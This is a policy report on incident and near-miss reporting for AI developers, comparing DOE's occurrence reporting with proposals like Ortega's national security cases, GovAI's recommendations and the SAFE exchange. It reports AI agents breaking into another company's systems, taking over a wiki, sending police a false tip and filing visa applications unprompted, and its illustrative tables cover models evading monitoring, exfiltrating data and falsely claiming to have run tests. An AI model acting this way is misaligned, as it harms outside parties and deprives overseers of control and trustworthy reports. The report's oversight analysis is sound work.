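President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel any state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. SB 53 allows California to accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, so developers might not have to report twice if a federal system is created.

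### Whether developers share near misses

AI developers do not seem to have a shared database of near misses, but several arrangements serve part of that purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the exchange is private, so outsiders cannot see how many incidents it includes. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, collects anonymized reports of attacks on AI systems and failures in them. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories, so it misses incidents that stay inside a company.

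Developers use each other's incident reports. One developer, apparently OpenAI, answered yes when asked in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organizations, to identify risks. A clearer example came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find three incidents within days or weeks. Anthropic later built tests based on what OpenAI had published and thanked the company for the details.

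That exchange worked because OpenAI chose to publish a dramatic case. Anthropic's January incident happened six months earlier, and all four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. If Anthropic had noticed the first one and reported it to a shared system, the partner's other customers could have checked their tests in the spring.

California may provide the first regular public count of AI incidents. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it, with identifying details removed. The legal definition of these incidents is so narrow that the summary could be nearly empty even after a year like 2026.

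## Whether the DOE system is a precedent for AI developers

Several researchers and policy groups want AI developers to report more than the law now requires, including near misses. Their usual model is aviation or commercial nuclear power. None of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 seems to be based on DOE's occurrence reporting, so anyone citing DOE as a precedent has to adapt arguments made about other industries and check them against DOE's record.

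### The proposals

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers studying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as possible blueprints for AI oversight. The NRC regulates power companies' reactors, while DOE mostly oversees its own sites. This difference may be why DOE gets so little attention.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model is not too dangerous, for example because it cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate the causes and order all relevant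 developers to improve their procedures. Ortega defends each step by pointing to similar rules for reactors, aircraft and dangerous biological research. In 2024, for instance, a nuclear utility had to notify the NRC because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

Wei and Heim (2025) are more cautious in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares incident reporting in nine US industries, including dams, pesticides and nuclear power, but not at DOE's laboratories. They favor collecting reports of near misses but doubt that the most admired system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), would suit AI. Pilots and other aviation workers use ASRS to report problems, including their own mistakes, in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. ASRS has received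 over two million reports since 1975, but when the rail regulator set up a similar program, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railroads took part.

The incidents of 2026 made the proposals more specific. In September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommended that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also called for independent investigations of serious cases and trials of "safe harbors", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

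The US government has also moved toward incident reporting for AI developers. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which also covers near misses.

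The case for a DOE-style system needs four premises:

1. Smaller failures that people can recognize come before serious ones.
2. Fixed thresholds get those failures reported.
3. Pooled reports change what people do.
4. Somebody has the power to require all this.

### Small failures before large ones

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organizations should treat near misses as evidence about the health of a whole AI deployment rather than dismiss them as isolated anecdotes. It draws partly on James Reason, whose work also shaped DOE's program on human error.

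DOE's record somewhat supports this premise. SLAC found 23 unjustified permits for live electrical work less than three months before its electrician was burned. But DOE did not show how often such warnings were followed by no accident, so their predictive value at its sites is unknown.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 AI incidents and finds conditions that a developer could look for in advance. In six incidents, the agent could not complete its task within the limits it had been given. Seven incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had intended for that use, such as a dormant public wiki.

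For nine other incidents, the published reports do not establish whether the agent could have succeeded within its limits. Impossible tasks may therefore have contributed to between 27 and 68 percent of the 22 cases. Even the higher figure would not show that such tasks are dangerous, because nobody has counted the impossible tasks on which agents simply gave up.

Only one of the 22 incidents happened in deployment. Ortega's plan covers publicly released systems, so it would probably have missed most of the others. However, Ortega notes that developers could also write national security cases for internal use.

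AI developers also have less time to learn from a warning. A 480-volt circuit is as dangerous today as in 2004, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may fail differently.

### What fixed thresholds catch

Before DOE had a clear list of criteria, Savannah River staff used their own judgment and reported 39 percent of significant reactor events to headquarters. A list leaves less room for judgment, but auditors later found that sites were misclassifying injuries despite detailed federal rules.

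Companies can also exploit gaps in a list. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of state data breach laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts of such data even when the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

AI rules already have gaps of this kind. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI notified EU authorities. California officials said the breach did not meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI.

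The federal guidance has a broader definition. A "control incident" happens when an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. A near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of such an incident.

This definition would include cases that DOE's excluded. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the attempt can be a near miss under the guidance. Under DOE's 2017 order, an event was not a near miss if a barrier worked.

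The drawback is that companies have to decide what is "significant" or "foreseeable". NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave more work on scoring for later. Two developers could therefore grade the same event differently. Ortega's test is tied to written claims and should be easier to apply, but as Ortega admits, it rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release to make sure it includes the main claims.

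### From a shared report to a changed practice

Passing lessons from one site to another was the weakest part of the DOE system. After DOE's electrical accidents, the clearest improvements came at the sites that had the accidents, and nobody measured whether the lessons prevented accidents elsewhere.

AI developers have done better at least once. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 quickly led other companies to find similar incidents of their own. But searching old records is one of the easiest responses to a report, and changing how staff design tests or how a model behaves is harder.

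The value of a shared report also depends on the investigation behind it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist teams investigate aviation accidents in detail, while public databases of AI incidents cover many industries and have no comparable investigators. An early report can lead other developers to the wrong remedy. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's first account of its hacking incidents blamed the test setup more than the model, and that the company later revised that account. A developer who acted on the first account might have fixed its test environments without addressing its own model's behavior.

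One advantage of software over electrical work is that a developer can change an agent's permissions centrally and replay the incident to see whether the change works, whereas DOE had to reach thousands of workers. Changing the model itself is harder. Wei and Heim observe that AI safety failures are probabilistic, so developers cannot simply patch them as they would a security flaw.

GovAI recommends requiring developers to make plans to fix failures, and having somebody check whether they carry out those plans. DOE's experience strongly supports this, since even its most serious repeated problems often continued after the corrective actions.

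### The power to require reports

DOE could require reports through its contracts because it owns the laboratories. No government has this kind of control over OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest equivalent is a contract to buy their services. According to Wei and Heim, White House memoranda in 2024 required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. But a purchasing contract gives the government little control over what a company does for itself, and most of the known incidents happened in tests.

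Legislators can require AI developers to report incidents, as they did in California. A legal requirement could even last longer than DOE's, because legislators usually have to vote publicly to repeal a statute. DOE's ownership of its laboratories did not protect occurrence reporting when DOE itself decided to cancel the order in 2026.

Some developers may accept a legal duty to report. OpenAI plans to propose a federal mechanism for reporting misaligned behavior, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). A company that helps design the rules can narrow them, but DOE's contractors also helped write the criteria they report under.

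### Secrets, logs and copies

#### Competition and secrecy

DOE's laboratories compete for funding but have the same owner. AI companies sell rival products, and a report on a failed test could reveal how they train a model. Wei and Heim think this rivalry may discourage voluntary reporting. They also note that labor unions, which help run some of aviation's other programs, hardly exist in the AI industry.

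Airlines also compete, and their employees still report safety problems. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, by a pilot who has used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), attributes this to a neutral recipient, protection of the reporter's identity, and limited immunity for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. DOE's contractors protected secrets by leaving classified details out of their reports.

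That method would protect technical details better than it would protect companies' identities. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which one had an unusual incident. Hoefer adds that a candid report, which may state what engineers knew and when, could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. This is the main argument for safe harbors, and it applies more strongly to companies than to pilots because a company's report can expose the whole business to legal action.

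#### Automatic records

At a DOE laboratory, a near miss could go unrecorded if the only witness kept quiet. AI companies can log much of what their agents do, so a record may exist even if nobody mentions the event, but it is hard to find among so much activity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies now have tens of thousands of agents working internally at any given time, and that the agents' total running time far exceeds the hours of human labor.

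The first check in Anthropic's search of its records flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If people had spent one minute on each, the review would have taken about 153,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 77 people.

One of Anthropic's later disclosures suggests that detection can take much longer than reporting. In July 2026, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. California's reporting deadlines, like DOE's, start at discovery, so a similar rule would not have covered the two months before detection. A reporting rule for AI should therefore require both the date of the event and the date of detection, and perhaps set standards for monitoring.

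Disclosure still matters. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the takeover of a German wiki for weeks before the company acknowledged it, and better monitoring would not have shortened that delay.

#### Many copies of one model

A frayed cord at one laboratory signals a danger at another only if that laboratory has a similar cord. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so one report can reveal a fault in thousands of copies. This makes a report about a model more useful than a typical occurrence report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) goes further, arguing that severe misalignment in one company's model is evidence about every developer's models. It recommends that each developer explain why its own models should not be expected to behave similarly.

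A fault shared by copies of a model does not appear in every run. In the UK government's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Copies also work with different tools, permissions and instructions, so a report has to name the model and describe the setup.

Shared weights also make incidents hard to count. If 1,000 copies of a model make the same mistake, a company could file one report or 1,000. DOE's 2011 rule for recurring problems is a useful precedent because it called for a single report covering all the related events.

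Developers who publish a model's weights cannot see every copy. Matias and Zhang describe an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that public models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Reports about copies the developer cannot see would have to come from users, victims or the companies that host the copies.

### An illustration with six criteria

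The following criteria are illustrative, and no company or government uses them. The three levels and fixed list come from DOE, and the 24-hour deadline comes from Ortega.

| Criterion | Level | First report, counted from discovery | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent takes an uninstructed action that affects a person, organization or computer system outside the company | High | 24 hours | Within 60 days |
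| 2. A model disables, evades or deceives the company's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | High | 24 hours | Within 60 days |
| 3. An agent gains access that its task did not allow, with no known effect outside the company | Low | 10 business days | If known |
| 4. A required monitor or containment control stops working for more than an hour while a model is active | Low | 10 business days | If known |
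| 5. An agent attempts something covered by criteria 1 to 3, and the last remaining control stops it | Informational | Monthly list | Not required |
| 6. Reviewers find anything else that other developers could learn from | Informational | Monthly list | Not required |

Discovery is the moment a person or an automated reviewer concludes that the event probably happened. Every report must also state when the event took place.

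Four events show how the list works. The first is real and comes from Hoefer's account; the other three are invented.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A model that should have filled in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications | High, under criterion 1. One report covers all 20 |
| An agent tries to send internal data to an outside address. The first filter misses the attempt and the second blocks it | Informational, under criterion 5. This is a near miss |
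| A monitor fails for three hours during weekend training. A later search of the logs finds nothing wrong | Low, under criterion 4 |
| In about one of every 500 coding tasks, a model claims to have run tests that it skipped | Unclear |

The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. A reporting rule limited to serious harm would therefore not have covered the event, even though a model had acted on a live government service without permission.

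The skipped tests are hard to classify under the list. Each false claim might be an ordinary error, which is not reportable, or deception that weakens monitoring, which would make it a High event. A million tasks would produce about 2,000 such claims, and no single one would stand out. A manager could report the pattern under criterion 6, but would not have to.

DOE had similar trouble with injuries that develop slowly, because it designed its criteria for sudden events. A better criterion for AI would use a rate. For example, a developer could regularly check a random sample of tasks and report if the share in which the model made false claims doubled from one model version to the next.

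#### How the threshold changes the volume

Suppose that agents at one company attempt 20,000 forbidden actions in a month. The company has two controls, and each stops 99 percent of the attempts that reach it. The first stops 19,800 and the second stops 198 of the remaining 200, so two get through. The number of near misses depends on the definition:

| Definition of a near miss | Reports that month |
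|---|---|
| Any attempt that a control stops | 19,998 |
| Only an attempt that the last control stops, as in criterion 5 | 198 |
| DOE's 2017 rule, under which a working barrier rules out a near miss | 2 at most |

The broadest definition would produce about 240,000 reports a year from this one company, compared with about 1,000 of all kinds from DOE's sites. Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can overwhelm a reporting system, though companies could send such events as data for software to sort. Under DOE's rule, nearly all of the attempts would go unreported.

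The middle definition gives a manageable number, but one that is easy to misread. If the company added a third, equally effective control, the count would fall from 198 to about two, even though its agents misbehaved as often as before. The company should therefore also report how many tasks its agents performed and how many forbidden actions they attempted. Among the incidents it examined, *Deviant Machines* found such figures only for the UK government's test.

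### Three ways to organize the reports

A company could keep its reports to itself, share them in a confidential pool or send them to a government.

| | Company-only records | Confidential pool | Mandatory reports to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can learn from a report? | The company | Members, and others if the pool publishes its findings | Officials, and others if the government shares it |
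| Why report honestly? | No outsider sees the report | The pool protects identities and cannot punish | The law can punish silence |
| What is most likely to go wrong? | Nobody outside checks the company's decisions | Companies stay out or leave | Companies write for their lawyers |

#### Company-only records

Staff can write internal records quickly and candidly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an unnamed AI company whose staff report worrying behavior through an internal chat platform and can report rule-breaking anonymously. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI marks each case of misalignment as ready to disclose or sends it to a small or large investigation. Disagreements about disclosure go to the company's safety advisers and then to its leaders.

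So the company that had the problem makes the final decision, as DOE's contractors did when they categorized events. DOE at least had a Facility Representative on site who might notice a mistake. Also, when records stay inside one company, other companies that use the same outside testers cannot learn from them.

#### A confidential pool

The main proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft published in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish guidance, and it gives ASRS as an example of how this can work. The coalition behind the proposal has more than 120 member organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would have four business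 days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place and, as a private body, could not promise immunity from regulators or lawsuits. It would therefore lack one of the protections that the pilot credits for the success of ASRS. Low participation by railroads shows that a neutral recipient alone is not enough.

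The largest AI developers already have an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, but it is narrower, and Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and a model that misbehaves without an attacker does not clearly belong to any of these categories. However, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) does include loss of control among the risks that require better information sharing.

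#### Mandatory reports

A legal duty to report gets companies to participate. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90 percent of the reports in a central Food and Drug Administration database because the law requires them to. Kesari found that when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent. Companies may have improved their security because they feared exposure, so this finding is better evidence that reporting holds companies accountable than that it helps them learn from each other.

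Wei and Heim write that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and enforcement, because learning depends on candor and people are less candid when they fear punishment. DOE tried to use the same reports for both, since contractors also had to screen some of them for violations.

One solution is to base reporting requirements on severity. A proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and similar events, and voluntary for near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes another proposal, by Chatzipanagiotis, for the EU to separate reporting from liability and create independent investigators, as in aviation.

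GovAI would make near-miss reports mandatory too. DOE had such a rule and received fewer than 80 near-miss reports a year, which is a reason to doubt the proposal. But DOE had no complete record to check those reports against. An AI regulator could draw a random sample of a developer's logs, apply the reporting criteria and check how many of the qualifying events the developer had reported. This would make a duty to report near misses much easier to enforce at an AI company than it was at a laboratory, if the law also required developers to keep the logs and let inspectors read them.
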